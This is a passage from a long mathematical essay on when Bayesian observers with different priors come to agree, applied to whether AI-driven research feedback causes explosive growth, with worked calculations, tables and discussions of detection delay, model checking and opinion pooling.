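| Permanent 10% speed-up | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0 | mutually singular |
| Speed-up that compounds | 0.10 | about 10⁻²⁶² | 0 | mutually singular |

A sceptic can safely give the fading speed-up zero probability, because even a complete record could not reliably distinguish it from steady growth, and opinions about the future merge anyway. The second row is more of a problem for the sceptic. Someone who is certain of the steady law *with its exact arrival rate* has ruled out every other rate, including one only 10% higher. Miller and Sanchirico make a similar point about the fair-coin measure. Over a few tosses it looks like the least dogmatic measure available, but over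 infinite sequences it is highly dogmatic, since it assigns probability one to the share of heads tending to one half. A reasonable sceptic would spread belief over many steady rates.

That does not repair the zero on explosive feedback. Kakutani's result no longer applies directly once the rate is uncertain, because the waits are then not independent, but a more direct argument works. Under the feedback law the average waits shrink geometrically and add up to 19 months. Li and colleagues prove that in their model infinitely many improvements arrive in finite time with probability 1 if r is above 1, and with probability 0 if r is 1 or less, for any starting rate and any distribution of improvement sizes. So the event that infinitely many improvements arrive in finite time has probability 1 under every feedback law and probability 0 under every steady one.

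A zero prior on explosive feedback fails the theorem's condition even when the feedback doesn't produce singular growth. Suppose the arrival rate rises by a fixed amount with each improvement, as in the superexponential column of the earlier table of growth paths, which never reaches infinity. The waits then add up to an infinite total, but the overlaps with the steady law still fall towards zero, so the two laws are still mutually singular.

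### Finite records do not refute the zero

Every finite record is possible under both laws, because an exponential wait can have any positive length. Suppose ten improvements arrive, each after exactly the average wait under the feedback law. They take 17.7 months in total, compared with an average of 45 under steady growth. This record is about 450 times more probable under the feedback law. Under steady growth, ten improvements arrive that quickly about 0.7% of the time. Twenty improvements on the feedback schedule would take 18.9 months, and under steady growth they arrive that quickly about twice in a hundred million tries. The probability keeps falling as the number of improvements grows, but it never reaches zero.

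A sceptic with a prior of zero on feedback can always attribute the improvements to luck without violating Bayes' rule. An observer who started at one in a million would hold nearly the same view after the first ten improvements, with a posterior of about 0.04%, but would be nearly certain of feedback after twenty.

The distance between the sceptic's forecast and one made from the feedback law starts at 1 and stays there. QuantEcon shows this for any two mutually singular measures that allow the same finite records. The distance stays at 1 because some event has probability 1 for one observer and 0 for the other, and learning something both thought possible cannot change either probability.

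### The lopsided case

In practice, one side of the dispute has often ruled out explosive feedback while the other is unsure. The two sides are rarely each certain of a different law. Suppose the sceptic holds the steady law alone and the open-minded observer still gives each law a weight of one half. Then S is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, but Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to S.

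Since pₙ is always zero, the distance dₙ equals qₙ, the open-minded observer's current probability for feedback, which starts at 0.5. If growth is steady, the distance goes to zero and the open-minded observer comes to agree with the sceptic. In the example this would happen quickly, because ten waits of exactly 4.5 months would be about seven billion times more probable under the steady law. If growth is explosive, the distance goes to 1, and it reaches 0.998 after the ten improvements described above.

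Like the narrow and broad coin observers, the two also expect different things from the evidence. The sceptic is certain that they will come to agree, and so expects the other person to catch up in time. The open-minded observer gives agreement a probability of one half. Nielsen and Stewart considered a referee's suggestion that failures of absolute continuity could define "radical" disagreement. They objected that the relation would not be symmetric, since one person could disagree radically with someone who disagreed only modestly in return. That asymmetry seems to me more a fair description of this case than a defect in the definition.

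### Priors spread over r

Most forecasters are unsure of r and spread their belief over a range of values. Suppose both observers do this, and the sceptic's density over r is positive wherever the open-minded observer's is. If an event has probability zero under the sceptic's P, it has probability zero under the law for almost every value of r that the sceptic's density covers. That includes almost every value the open-minded observer's density covers, so the event also has probability zero under the open-minded observer's Q. If the two densities cover the same values, the observers' opinions merge, however differently they weight those values. For example, the sceptic can put 99.9% of the weight below 1 and spread the remaining 0.1% over the values above it.

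Merging fails if one observer's density stops at r = 1. Li and colleagues quote an estimate of r whose 90% credible interval runs from 0.727 to 2.094. For illustration, they fit a log-normal prior to that interval, which gives a 74% probability that r is above 1. A sceptic could use the same prior but cut it off at 1 and rescale the rest. The sceptic and an observer with the full prior would then be like the narrow and broad coin observers, and the observer with the full prior would give them a 26% chance of ever agreeing.

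Positive weight above 1 does not guarantee merging either, if that weight is on laws other than the true one. A sceptic might give a weight of 0.001 to a single feedback law with ℓ = 0.27 when the truth is ℓ = 0.28. The overlap between those two laws also falls towards zero as the waits accumulate, so they are mutually singular. The sceptic would come to believe in explosive feedback, because the law with ℓ = 0.27 fits far better than steady growth, but the distance between the sceptic's forecast of the entire future and the true one would stay at 1.

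The open-minded observer can make the same mistake about steady growth, because a smooth density over r gives zero probability to r being exactly 1. If the sceptic holds the steady law and growth really is steady, the distance between their predictions for the entire future stays at 1, as it does between a smooth prior and a coin's exact bias. In the lopsided case, their opinions merged under steady growth only because the open-minded observer had put positive probability on the steady law itself. To be able to agree fully with both camps, an observer needs positive probability on r = 1 and a spread of probability on both sides of it.

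### Observations and months

The theorem describes what happens as the number of observations goes to infinity, not as time does. These two limits are very different under singular growth. The table shows the average arrival times of improvements in the example, where the blow-up comes after 19 months on average.

| Improvement | Average date under steady growth | Average date under feedback | Average time left before the blow-up |
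|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 22.5 months | 14.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 10th | 45 months | 17.7 months | 1.3 months |
| 20th | 90 months | 18.9 months | 2.6 days |
| 40th | 180 months | 19.0 months | 17 minutes |

An observer who logged every improvement would collect infinitely many observations before the finite blow-up date, and any positive p would be enough for merging by then. An observer who takes one reading a month would have only about 19 before the equation breaks down, so they would not reach the theorem's limit. Li and colleagues calculate that the blow-up date falls between 9.7 and 31.9 months in 90% of cases, so a monthly observer might get nine readings or 31. The monthly record is also a summary of the full one, so it cannot separate the two laws any better than the full record can.

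Nobody could log improvements that arrive minutes apart, and the last row of the table is a sign that the equation no longer describes anything real. With a fixed deployment delay there is no blow-up, so monthly readings can continue indefinitely, and a sceptic with a near-zero prior on explosive feedback has unlimited time to change their mind.

What counts as one improvement is also a choice, so a larger count does not by itself mean more evidence. If each improvement raises A by 1% instead of doubling it, about 15 arrive in the first month, but each raises the arrival rate by only 0.4% and so gives much less evidence about which law is true.

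### Is the condition necessary?

A sceptic with a zero prior generally cannot reach agreement by another route. Suppose an event B has zero probability under the sceptic's P and positive probability under the open-minded observer's Q. The sceptic's probability for B stays at zero after any finite record with positive probability under P. If B is true and the record eventually settles the question, the observer's probability for B tends to 1, with probability 1 under Q. The gap between their probabilities for B therefore tends to 1, so their forecasts cannot merge.

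The necessity result of Pomatto and colleagues holds even for a weaker notion of merging than the one Blackwell and Dubins used. In this weaker sense, a large distance must become improbable under Q as the data accumulate, but the distance need not go to zero on almost every path.

Miller and Sanchirico approach the link through bets. Suppose that after ten improvements, one person is certain of the steady law and another has become convinced of the feedback law. The first thinks there is a 20% chance that the next improvement will arrive within a month, and the second thinks there is a 96% chance. If they bet on it, with the second person receiving $1.09 if it does and paying $1.52 if it doesn't, each expects to gain $1. They can make a new bet at every improvement, with the stakes reset each time, and by the law of large numbers each is certain that their own average gain will tend to $1.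 They cannot both be right, so each is certain of something that the other thinks impossible.

Their proof extends this to any two observers. Whenever the two disagree by more than some fixed amount about an event that will be settled in finite time, they bet on it and wait for the result before betting again. If the open-minded observer thinks such disagreements might go on forever, that observer must also think it possible to win on average forever, which the sceptic thinks impossible. Absolute continuity doesn't allow this, so it rules out endless disagreement. This proves the theorem again without likelihood ratios.

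Miller and Sanchirico conclude that absolute continuity is too close to convergence itself to explain it. They point out that an observer's measure amounts to a separate set of probabilities for the next observation after every possible history. If two people filled in those probabilities independently, there would be no reason for them to start matching after a long enough history. This is a serious objection to any claim that rational people must eventually agree. It is weaker when both sides accept the same family of models with a few unknown parameters, and Miller and Sanchirico accept that absolute continuity can be reasonable in that case. The observers in this dispute are in that position only insofar as both accept something like the feedback equation and disagree about r.

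### Consensus or polarisation

Nielsen and Stewart work out what happens when the condition holds only in part. Any measure Q can be split into two pieces relative to P:

Q = δ · Qᵃ + (1 − δ) · Qˢ

Here Qᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to P, Qˢ and P are mutually singular, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the degree of absolute continuity. Their *consensus-or-polarisation law* states that an observer with measure Q gives probability δ to the distance dₙ going to 0 and probability 1 − δ to its going to 1. An observer who gave positive probability to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever, would be incoherent.

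The proof treats Q as a random choice between the two pieces, with probability δ of Qᵃ and 1 − δ of Qˢ. Under Qᵃ, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies and the opinions merge. Under Qˢ, some event is certain that is impossible under P, and conditioning cannot change that. In the lopsided case, δ is one half for the open-minded observer and 1 for the sceptic. For the observer with the full log-normal curve, facing the sceptic who cut it off at r = 1, δ is 0.26.

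The theorem places three conditions on the evidence. It must be *increasing*, meaning that observers keep earlier observations as they gain new ones. It must be *complete*, meaning that the observations would eventually settle every event the observers have opinions about. And it must be *shared*, meaning that any finite record with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P.

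The last condition fails for a sceptic who is more extreme than any considered so far. Suppose this sceptic is certain that successive improvements always arrive at least a month apart. A two-week wait then has probability zero under the sceptic's measure, so if one occurs, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. Such a wait refutes this sceptic outright, whereas no record can refute the sceptic who believes in steady growth with random waits. Completeness is harder to secure in practice. A record of time horizons could eventually show whether progress keeps accelerating, but two observers who agreed about that might still disagree about whether AI research labour was the cause, and the law does not cover questions that the record never settles.

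## How much data does it take to move a near-zero prior?

A sceptic with a tiny positive p will eventually come to agree with the open-minded observer, but the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't say when. Bayes' rule can, once both hypotheses assign probabilities to the data. Taking natural logarithms of its odds form turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(likelihood ratio)

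When p is small, the log of the prior odds is very close to −ln(1/p), so the sceptic reaches even odds when the log-likelihood ratio reaches about ln(1/p). That is 4.6 for a p of 10⁻², 13.8 for 10⁻⁶ and 27.6 for 10⁻¹². Reaching even odds from a prior of 10⁻¹² takes only six times as much evidence as from 10⁻², though the prior is ten billion times smaller. Going from even odds to 99% adds another 4.6 to the required log-likelihood ratio, whatever the prior was.

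If explosive feedback is real, the expected log-likelihood ratio in its favour is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two hypotheses. Divergences add up over independent observations, so one can estimate how long a sceptic with a small prior p will take to reach roughly even odds by adding the expected contribution of each observation until the total reaches ln(1/p).

This is an average, and individual records vary around it. When the evidence consists of many weak pieces, the variance of the total, in nats, is about twice its mean. If a sceptic with a p of 10⁻² gathers enough data to expect 4.6 nats of evidence, the actual total will typically be within 3 nats of that, a factor of about 20 in the odds either way. For a p of 10⁻¹², the range is 27.6 plus or minus 7.4 nats. Roughly half of sceptics will have crossed even odds by the time they have gathered the expected amount of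 data.

The same arithmetic limits the chance of being converted by mistake. If growth is steady, the likelihood ratio is a martingale that starts at 1, like the ratio Zₙ in the proof of the theorem, so the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/p is at most p. A sceptic who starts at one in a million can check the odds after every observation and still has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching even odds by mistake. This guarantee depends on the sceptic having the right probability law for steady growth.

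### Two fixed growth rates

The simplest case has two rival growth rates that never change. Suppose each monthly reading of growth comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Its mean is a if the sceptic is right and b if the rival hypothesis is right. For a reading x, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the rival is

[(x − a)² − (x − b)²] / (2σ²) = (b − a)(x − (a + b)/2) / σ²

If the rival is right, x averages b, so each reading contributes (b − a)²/(2σ²) on average. The number of readings needed is then

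n ≈ 2σ² · ln(1/p) / (b − a)²

The amount of data needed to move a near-zero prior p is proportional to ln(1/p), because each reading adds the same amount to the log-odds on average. Suppose steady growth doubles A every 4.5 months, which is 0.154 a month in ln A, and the noise in each monthly reading has a standard deviation of the same size. If the true rate is twice as high, each reading adds 0.5, and sceptics with priors of 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹² need about 10, 28 and 56 months of data to reach even odds. If the true rate is only 10% higher, each reading adds 0.005, and even the sceptic with a prior of 10⁻² needs about 77 years.

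The total can also grow more slowly. In QuantEcon's Gaussian examples, where one observer expects item m to have mean μₘ instead of 0, item m adds μₘ²/2 if that observer is right. When μₘ is 2/√m, as in the example where the forecasts never merge, the total grows only like the logarithm of the number of items. The three sceptics then need about 6, 560 and 560,000 items. When μₘ is 2/m, the total never exceeds 3.3 on average, which is enough to bring a prior of about 4% to even odds but not enough for a much smaller prior. This second case meets the theorem's condition, as does the speed-up that fades away, so the forecasts merge even though the data are never enough to determine which observer was right.

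Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove a general version of the rule for a slightly different problem. A monitor watches a stream of data whose distribution changes at an unknown date. It must raise an alarm soon after the change, with no more than one false alarm per 1/α observations on average. As α shrinks, the shortest achievable delay approaches the number of observations at which the cumulative divergence reaches ln(1/α), so the false alarm rate α takes the place of p. The proof requires the cumulative divergence to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of observations, a condition that the 2/√m example just fails.

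They also analyze a change that accelerates. Their motivating example is a pandemic, where daily infections are steady until a new wave begins and then grow roughly exponentially. If the mean of the data grows exponentially after the change, the delay grows only with the logarithm of ln(1/α), so even an extremely cautious monitor waits slightly longer than a moderately cautious one.

### When growth accelerates

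Explosive feedback falls between those extremes. Wait k, counting from 0, has arrival rate c under the steady-growth law and c · e^(kℓ) under the feedback law, so the rival hypotheses grow further apart as the record lengthens. If wait k turns out to last a time t, its log-likelihood ratio in favour of feedback is

kℓ − (e^(kℓ) − 1) · c · t

Under feedback the average wait is e^(−kℓ)/c. Substituting this for t gives the expected contribution of wait k,

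kℓ − 1 + e^(−kℓ)

which is about (kℓ)²/2 while kℓ is small. The first wait contributes nothing, since both laws predict the same rate for it. The sum of k² over the first n waits is about n³/3, so after n improvements the total is

ℓ²n³/6

Setting this equal to ln(1/p) gives n ≈ (6 · ln(1/p) / ℓ²)^(1/3), so the number of improvements needed grows with the cube root of ln(1/p). Because the tenth improvement gives the sceptic much more evidence than the second, making the prior a million times smaller only slightly increases the number needed.

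The cube-root approximation works when each improvement is small. Once kℓ is well above 1, a wait contributes about kℓ − 1 and the total grows like ℓn²/2. The number needed then grows with the square root of ln(1/p), which is still far slower than growth in proportion to ln(1/p).

Evidence in the other direction accumulates at a different rate because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. This is why, in the earlier example of ten doublings, a record on the steady schedule favoured steady growth by billions to one, while a record on the feedback schedule favoured feedback by only about 450 to one. A short wait is fairly common under steady growth, but the feedback law predicts a tenth wait of about 12 days, which makes a wait of 4.5 months almost impossible.

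### Li and colleagues' detection law

Li and colleagues study a related question without a prior. An observer who knows the starting arrival rate and ℓ watches the first n waits, then decides once between steady growth and feedback. They calculate how large n must be for each kind of error to have probability at most α.

When ℓ is small, the log-likelihood ratio is approximately normal. Its mean is ℓ²n³/6 if feedback is real and minus that if growth is steady, and its variance is ℓ²n³/3 in both cases. The best test checks whether the ratio favours feedback at all, so an error occurs when the total lands on the wrong side of zero. The mean is √(ℓ²n³/12) standard deviations away from zero. Setting this equal to z, the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α, gives their *cube-root law*:

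n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

For α = 5%, z is 1.645 and the constant is 3.19. The exact thresholds were also computed for an illustrative calibration, in which s is 0.39 and A initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected date of decision | Expected time left before blow-up | 90% range for time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
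| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| 100% (doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The expected log-likelihood ratio at the first three of these thresholds is between 4.6 and 4.8. Data that satisfy a conventional 5% test therefore bring a sceptic who started at about one in a hundred to even odds, but leave one who started at one in a million far short of that.

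A sceptic who hears only the result of such a test learns even less. With both error rates at 5%, a positive result is 19 times as probable under feedback as without it, even if the underlying data favour feedback much more strongly. That result would raise a prior of 1% to 16%, and a prior of one in a million to about one in 50,000. People who want to persuade a sceptic with a near-zero prior should therefore show the full data.

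### Three priors on the same calibration

The next table applies the ln(1/p) rule to Li and colleagues' model. For each prior, it gives the first improvement at which the expected log-likelihood ratio is large enough for even odds, and the expected time from then until the blow-up. Li and colleagues did not do this arithmetic, and they chose the calibration for illustration, so the figures are not a forecast of AI progress.

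| Prior p | 1% improvements | Months left (of 16.7) | 10% improvements | Months left (of 17.0) | Doublings | Months left (of 19.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 128 | 10.1 | 31 | 5.4 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 188 | 8.0 | 45 | 3.2 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 10⁻¹² | 240 | 6.6 | 58 | 2.0 | 19 | 0.1 |

The counts include the uninformative first wait. Some would be one lower if the evidence were slightly stronger. With doublings, for example, nine improvements give expected evidence of 4.58, just short of the 4.60 that a prior of 10⁻² requires. The cube-root formula alone would give 122, 177 and 222 for improvements of 1%, which is slightly too few. Its counts for doublings, 7, 10 and 13, are much too low because kℓ soon exceeds 1.

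On this calibration, whether progress is smooth or lumpy matters more than how small the sceptic's prior is. With 1% improvements, a sceptic who starts at one in a trillion reaches even odds about three and a half months after one who starts at one in a hundred. With the prior held at one in a million, changing the improvements from 1% to doublings cuts the expected time left from eight months to about 13 days.

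When progress comes in large steps, evidence arrives later because there are few events to learn from. With doublings, the first improvement takes 4.5 months on average and gives no evidence about ℓ. Improvements of 1% provide dozens of waits in the same time. When a sceptic reaches even odds, the expected share of the time remaining is e^(−nℓ), and for small improvements nℓ is roughly (6ℓ · ln(1/p))^(1/3). As improvements get smaller, nℓ goes to zero, so in the limit of perfectly smooth progress any near-zero prior would move almost at once.

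That conclusion depends heavily on the model. Doubling A takes about 70 improvements of 1%, and learning is faster because there are 70 independent waits. Li and colleagues point out that grouping several exponential waits into one generally produces a wait that is not exponential, so the columns of the table describe different possible worlds rather than different ways of counting in the same world. They also acknowledge that the size of an improvement has no direct empirical counterpart.

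The time left may also be too short for a response. Li and colleagues calculate that a response taking twelve months must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Their calibration starts at 4.5 months, so even an observer who was certain of feedback from the outset would already be late, and the sceptic's delay in updating makes no difference for such a response.

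### When the observer knows less

The calculations so far assume an observer who sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate c and ℓ, but nobody who follows AI progress is in that position.

**The starting rate.** A mistaken baseline can create strong false evidence. Suppose growth really is steady, improvements are 1% each, and they arrive 50% faster than the sceptic's assumed rate c. Early on, the feedback law fits this record better than steady growth at rate c, simply because it allows for short waits. After about 200 improvements the expected log-likelihood ratio in favour of feedback is 9.4, a factor of roughly 12,000, although there is no feedback. If growth then stays steady the ratio eventually collapses, since the feedback law predicts ever shorter waits that do not come. In the meantime a sceptic with a p of 10⁻² would be nearly certain of something false. (Other causes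 of real acceleration, such as growing budgets, could mislead in a similar way.)

An observer who doesn't know c can only compare the waits with one another. Li and colleagues construct a likelihood ratio that depends only on each wait's share of the total time. These shares carry less information than the waits would if c were known, because a steadily rising rate looks partly like a higher constant rate. For small improvements, fitting the best constant removes three-quarters of the signal. The sum of k² is about n³/3, while the sum of squared deviations of k from its mean is about n³/12. This suggests that the observer needs 4^(1/3), or about 1.59, times as many improvements as one who knows c, though Li and colleagues have not proved it.

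For a record in which every wait has its average length, their ratio gives somewhat smaller increases. With 1% improvements, the three sceptics need 195, 282 and 355 improvements instead of 128, 188 and 240, which leaves 7.8, 5.6 and 4.2 months. With doublings, they need 12, 18 and 23, and 23 doublings leave about a day. Knowing the baseline therefore helps but isn't essential.

Li and colleagues show that no test with a fixed number of improvements works for every positive feedback strength ℓ, because a small enough ℓ makes the two laws nearly identical over any given finite record. A useful test therefore has to specify the smallest ℓ it is meant to detect.

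A Bayesian sceptic can handle this by dividing p among several values of ℓ. If the sceptic splits p evenly over 100 values and one of them is right, the right law has a weight of p/100, so the sceptic needs at most an extra ln(100), or about 4.6, of log evidence. For a sceptic at one in a million who is watching 1% improvements, this raises the number of improvements needed from 188 to 208 and adds about 18 days. Liang and colleagues reach a compatible result for alarms. If the unknown growth parameter lies in a bounded range, a procedure that estimates it as data arrive has the same delay, to a first approximation, as one given its true value.

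If r is only slightly above 1, evidence accumulates slowly, but the explosion also takes longer to arrive. With r = 1.05 and 1% improvements, a sceptic with a prior of one in a million needs about 710 improvements, which take just over three years. The expected blow-up is then still seven and a half years away. Li and colleagues' log-normal prior for r gives slow cases like this a non-negligible probability. Given r above 1, the deterministic blow-up takes more than five years with probability 15% and more than ten with probability 7%.

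Li and colleagues assume that acceleration begins with the first observation. If feedback could have begun in any of the last 60 months, the sceptic can divide the prior p among those months, which adds up to ln(60), or about 4.1, to the log evidence needed. Observations from before the true start provide no evidence of acceleration.

Later data can also move the estimated start of a change to an earlier time. Liang and colleagues give an example with three readings of 1, 0 and 10, where the rival hypothesis is a mean that grows by a factor of e at each step after the change. After two readings, the data count against a change at the first reading. After the third, the first reading is the best estimate of when the change began. An observer who concluded that nothing happened last year may therefore have to revise that conclusion because of this year's data.

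Li and colleagues' ideal observer sees each effective improvement and its exact arrival time, while real observers see model releases, papers and partial verification. They give the example of the 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The release could count as 722 new ideas, 719, 372 or fewer, and the model takes that choice as given. A sceptic who sees only such a summary of the improvements will need at least as much data as the ideal observer, and often much more.

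### Deployment delay

The months left before blow-up in the tables exist only if new systems improve the research workforce immediately, since any fixed deployment delay removes the singularity. Li and colleagues' proof is short. Let B = A^β. With a delay D, the feedback equation becomes

dB/dt = C · B(t − D)^r

where C is a constant. Over any stretch of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values of B that are already in the past and therefore finite. B cannot become infinite during that stretch, nor during the next one, and so on. They prove the corresponding result for random improvements, where only finitely many can arrive in any finite time. Their proof assumes that all the feedback passes through the delayed channel, so it doesn't cover a system that also has an instantaneous one.

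Removing the singularity gives the sceptic more time but also weakens the evidence. The table compares these effects using the earlier monthly readings of growth, with independent noise as large as one month's steady growth. It shows the month in which each sceptic expects to reach even odds if the rival hypothesis is true. In the delayed case, growth was steady before month zero and the workforce uses AI that is three months old. As before, the figures come from an illustrative calibration.

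| Prior p | Fixed rate, twice as fast | Feedback without delay | Feedback with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | month 10 | month 12 | month 19 |
| 10⁻⁶ | month 28 | month 14 | month 24 |
| 10⁻¹² | month 56 | month 15 | month 27 |

The fixed-rate column grows in proportion to ln(1/p), while the feedback columns flatten out. Without a delay, the blow-up comes at 16.65 months, and the most extreme sceptic is persuaded less than two months before it. With the delay, persuading that sceptic takes a year longer, but there is no blow-up. The growth rate at month 12 is then 1.7 times its starting value, compared with 3.2 times without the delay, and it keeps rising.

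A sceptic who becomes convinced of acceleration in this way still does not know whether it is singular. Ord warns against using doubling times to decide this. Suppose each trip around the feedback loop takes three months, and successive trips multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and keeps falling towards zero. Yet there are only four trips a year, and A is finite at every date. Singular growth depends instead on the time per trip, which Ord calls the *generation time*. The sceptic would need data on how long each new system takes to train and deploy, as well as on how capable it is, to tell the two kinds of explosive feedback apart.

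## What can move an observer whose prior is exactly zero?

If the prior p is exactly zero, ln(1/p) is infinite, so no amount of data is enough to move the observer. After data E, Bayes' rule gives explosive feedback the probability P(feedback and E) / P(E). The numerator can't exceed P(feedback), which is zero, so the posterior stays at zero for any data the observer thought possible.

Dogmatic sceptics still change their minds about other things. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes how, when all of a Bayesian's hypotheses are false, the posterior concentrates on those closest to the true process in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a sceptic is certain of steady growth but unsure of its rate, and improvements arrive exactly on the average feedback schedule from the earlier example. After ten doublings, the sceptic expects a doubling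 about every 1.8 months, but the next takes nine days. After twenty, the sceptic expects one a month, but the next takes 15 hours. The estimated rate keeps rising but always lags behind the true rate, while the probability of feedback stays at zero.

### Checking the model against the data

The statistician George Box thought that science needs two kinds of inference. *Estimation* uses Bayes' rule to weigh the hypotheses inside a model. *Criticism* asks whether the model as a whole could plausibly have produced the data. For criticism, Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, averages the model's predictions over its prior, which gives a probability for every possible record y before any data arrive:

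p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

The check is the total probability of all the records that are at least as improbable as the one observed. Box illustrates it with ten trials and an unknown success rate. His prior for the rate has a mean of 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials. Three successes give a check value of 49%, which is no cause for concern, while eight would give 0.13%. Yet the posterior after eight successes looks ordinary, with a mean of 0.4, because it is calculated by assuming the model is correct.

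Gelman and Shalizi prefer to fit the model first, simulate new records from the posterior and see whether they resemble the real one. The result depends heavily on which feature of the record the sceptic compares. If the sceptic compares the total time the ten doublings took, using a standard vague prior on the rate, the simulated total exceeds the real one exactly half the time for any record, because the sceptic used the real total to estimate the rate. A better feature is the share of the total time taken by the last five doublings. Under steady growth this share averages one half, whatever the growth rate. On the feedback schedule it is 21%, and steady growth produces a share that low only 2.2% of the time. With twenty doublings, the last ten take 6% of the time, which steady growth would produce about five times in a hundred million.

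A sceptic who sees this result may discard the model and build a new prior that gives feedback some weight. Gelman and Shalizi did something similar in a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias. Their first model assumed that redrawing shifts the bias by a constant amount, so it gave probability zero to any other pattern. Bayes' rule could not have changed that, however many election results came in. A graph of the data against the fitted lines showed that the assumption was wrong. Under the replacement model, the main effect of redrawing was to reduce bias, whichever party it had favoured.

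This procedure differs from conditioning in three ways. First, it needs no rival hypothesis. Physicists around 1900 could similarly see that Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had a replacement. Second, it takes into account the probability of records that never occurred. Third, it does not determine the new prior, so two sceptics who reject the same model on the same day may then assign quite different probabilities to feedback.

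Strict Bayesians object to all of this. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who wrote that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". He argues that if a model contains every hypothesis a person is willing to entertain, that person cannot reject it without giving up on probability models altogether. Any other hypotheses the person is willing to entertain should have been in the model from the start.

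A sceptic who plans to revise in this way can also lose money. Someone who gives feedback probability zero should be willing to give away a ticket that pays $100 if feedback is real. If the check later fails and the sceptic moves to 50%, they should be willing to buy the ticket back for $50. They can lose on this pair of trades but cannot gain. Not everyone accepts that such arguments bind a rational person over time. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, report that the arguments are controversial and are themselves suspicious of rules about how opinions must change.

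Gelman and Shalizi reply that a prior is one more assumption, chosen partly for convenience, and that data can discredit it like any other. They don't see it as a statement of belief, because most statisticians think that every model they use is false, so their real degree of belief in the whole set of hypotheses is zero. This helps a sceptic whose zero came with a convenient family of curves, who can give it up without inconsistency. A sceptic whose zero is a considered judgement that feedback is impossible would have to admit that the judgement was wrong.

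A guide for defence programme managers from AFIT, the US Air Force's institute of technology, recommends Box's check as a safeguard against badly chosen priors that can make acceptance of a new system inevitable. Box also imagined ten teams studying the same problem from different starting points, with different ideas about which variables matter. He thought they could well reach similar conclusions by repeatedly criticising and revising their models. They would then agree without absolute continuity, but Box offered this as an observation about science, not a theorem.

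### Hypotheses that nobody had considered

Some people have no probability for explosive feedback because they have never thought of it, which is different from rejecting the idea and giving it a probability of zero. Most people who argue about AI today have heard of the idea, but a forecaster who only considered values of r up to 1 may well not have noticed that larger values were possible.

Bayes' rule doesn't cover the discovery of a new hypothesis either, since it assumes that the list of hypotheses is complete from the start. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the best-known rule for this case in 2013, called *reverse Bayesianism*. When a new hypothesis is added, the probabilities of the old ones shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gave steady growth 80% and a plateau 20%, then discovers the feedback hypothesis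 and gives it 10%. The others fall to 72% and 18%, which is still four to one.

The rule does not determine where the 10% comes from. It can also get the ratios wrong, because a new idea sometimes changes how plausible the old ones are relative to each other. A forecaster who realises that AI systems could do AI research may conclude that a plateau is less plausible relative to steady growth, since it would have to happen despite the extra labour.

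The date attached to the new weight matters even more. Suppose a forecaster considered only steady growth until after ten doublings on the feedback schedule. The record is about 450 times more probable under feedback than under steady growth at the expected rate. If the forecaster decides that feedback deserved 1% *before* the record began, Bayes' rule raises it to 82%. If they give it 1% *today*, having already taken the record into account, it stays at 1%. The first choice uses the evidence, but a forecaster who knows the record will find it hard to say what weight they would have chosen without knowing it.

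An observer could instead reserve some probability from the start for "none of the above". Gelman and Shalizi think this fails because nobody can say how probable the data are under a hypothesis with no content. The same record could make "none of the above" almost certain or almost impossible, depending on the likelihood the observer makes up for it. In practice, most forecasters who keep such a reserve use it as a reminder to look for new hypotheses, which doesn't require a likelihood.

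### Averaging opinions

Stewart and Ojea Quintana (2017) point out in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* that people can also reach consensus at once by combining their probabilities, even when nobody can collect more evidence. Whether this raises a prior of zero depends on the kind of average they use.

A *linear* pool takes a weighted average of the observers' probabilities. A *geometric* pool raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The table shows equal-weight pools of a sceptic and an open-minded observer who gives feedback a 50% probability.

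| Sceptic's p | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 25% | 0.1% |
| 10⁻¹² | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 0 | 25% | 0 |

A linear pool gives the hypothesis almost the same probability whether the sceptic's prior is a millionth or zero, but a geometric pool makes the group's probability zero if even one member's prior is zero, however many people disagree.

A sceptic who adopts the linear pool satisfies the Blackwell–Dubins condition, because the pooled opinion gives positive weight to the open-minded observer's measure. But the result depends on whether the observers pool before or after they see the evidence. If they pool first and then see the ten fast doublings, the pooled 25% rises to 99.3%. If they see the doublings first, the open-minded observer reaches 99.8%, the sceptic stays at zero, and their average is 49.9%. The geometric pool gives the same result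 in either order, which is 31% if the sceptic starts at one in a million and zero if the sceptic starts at zero.

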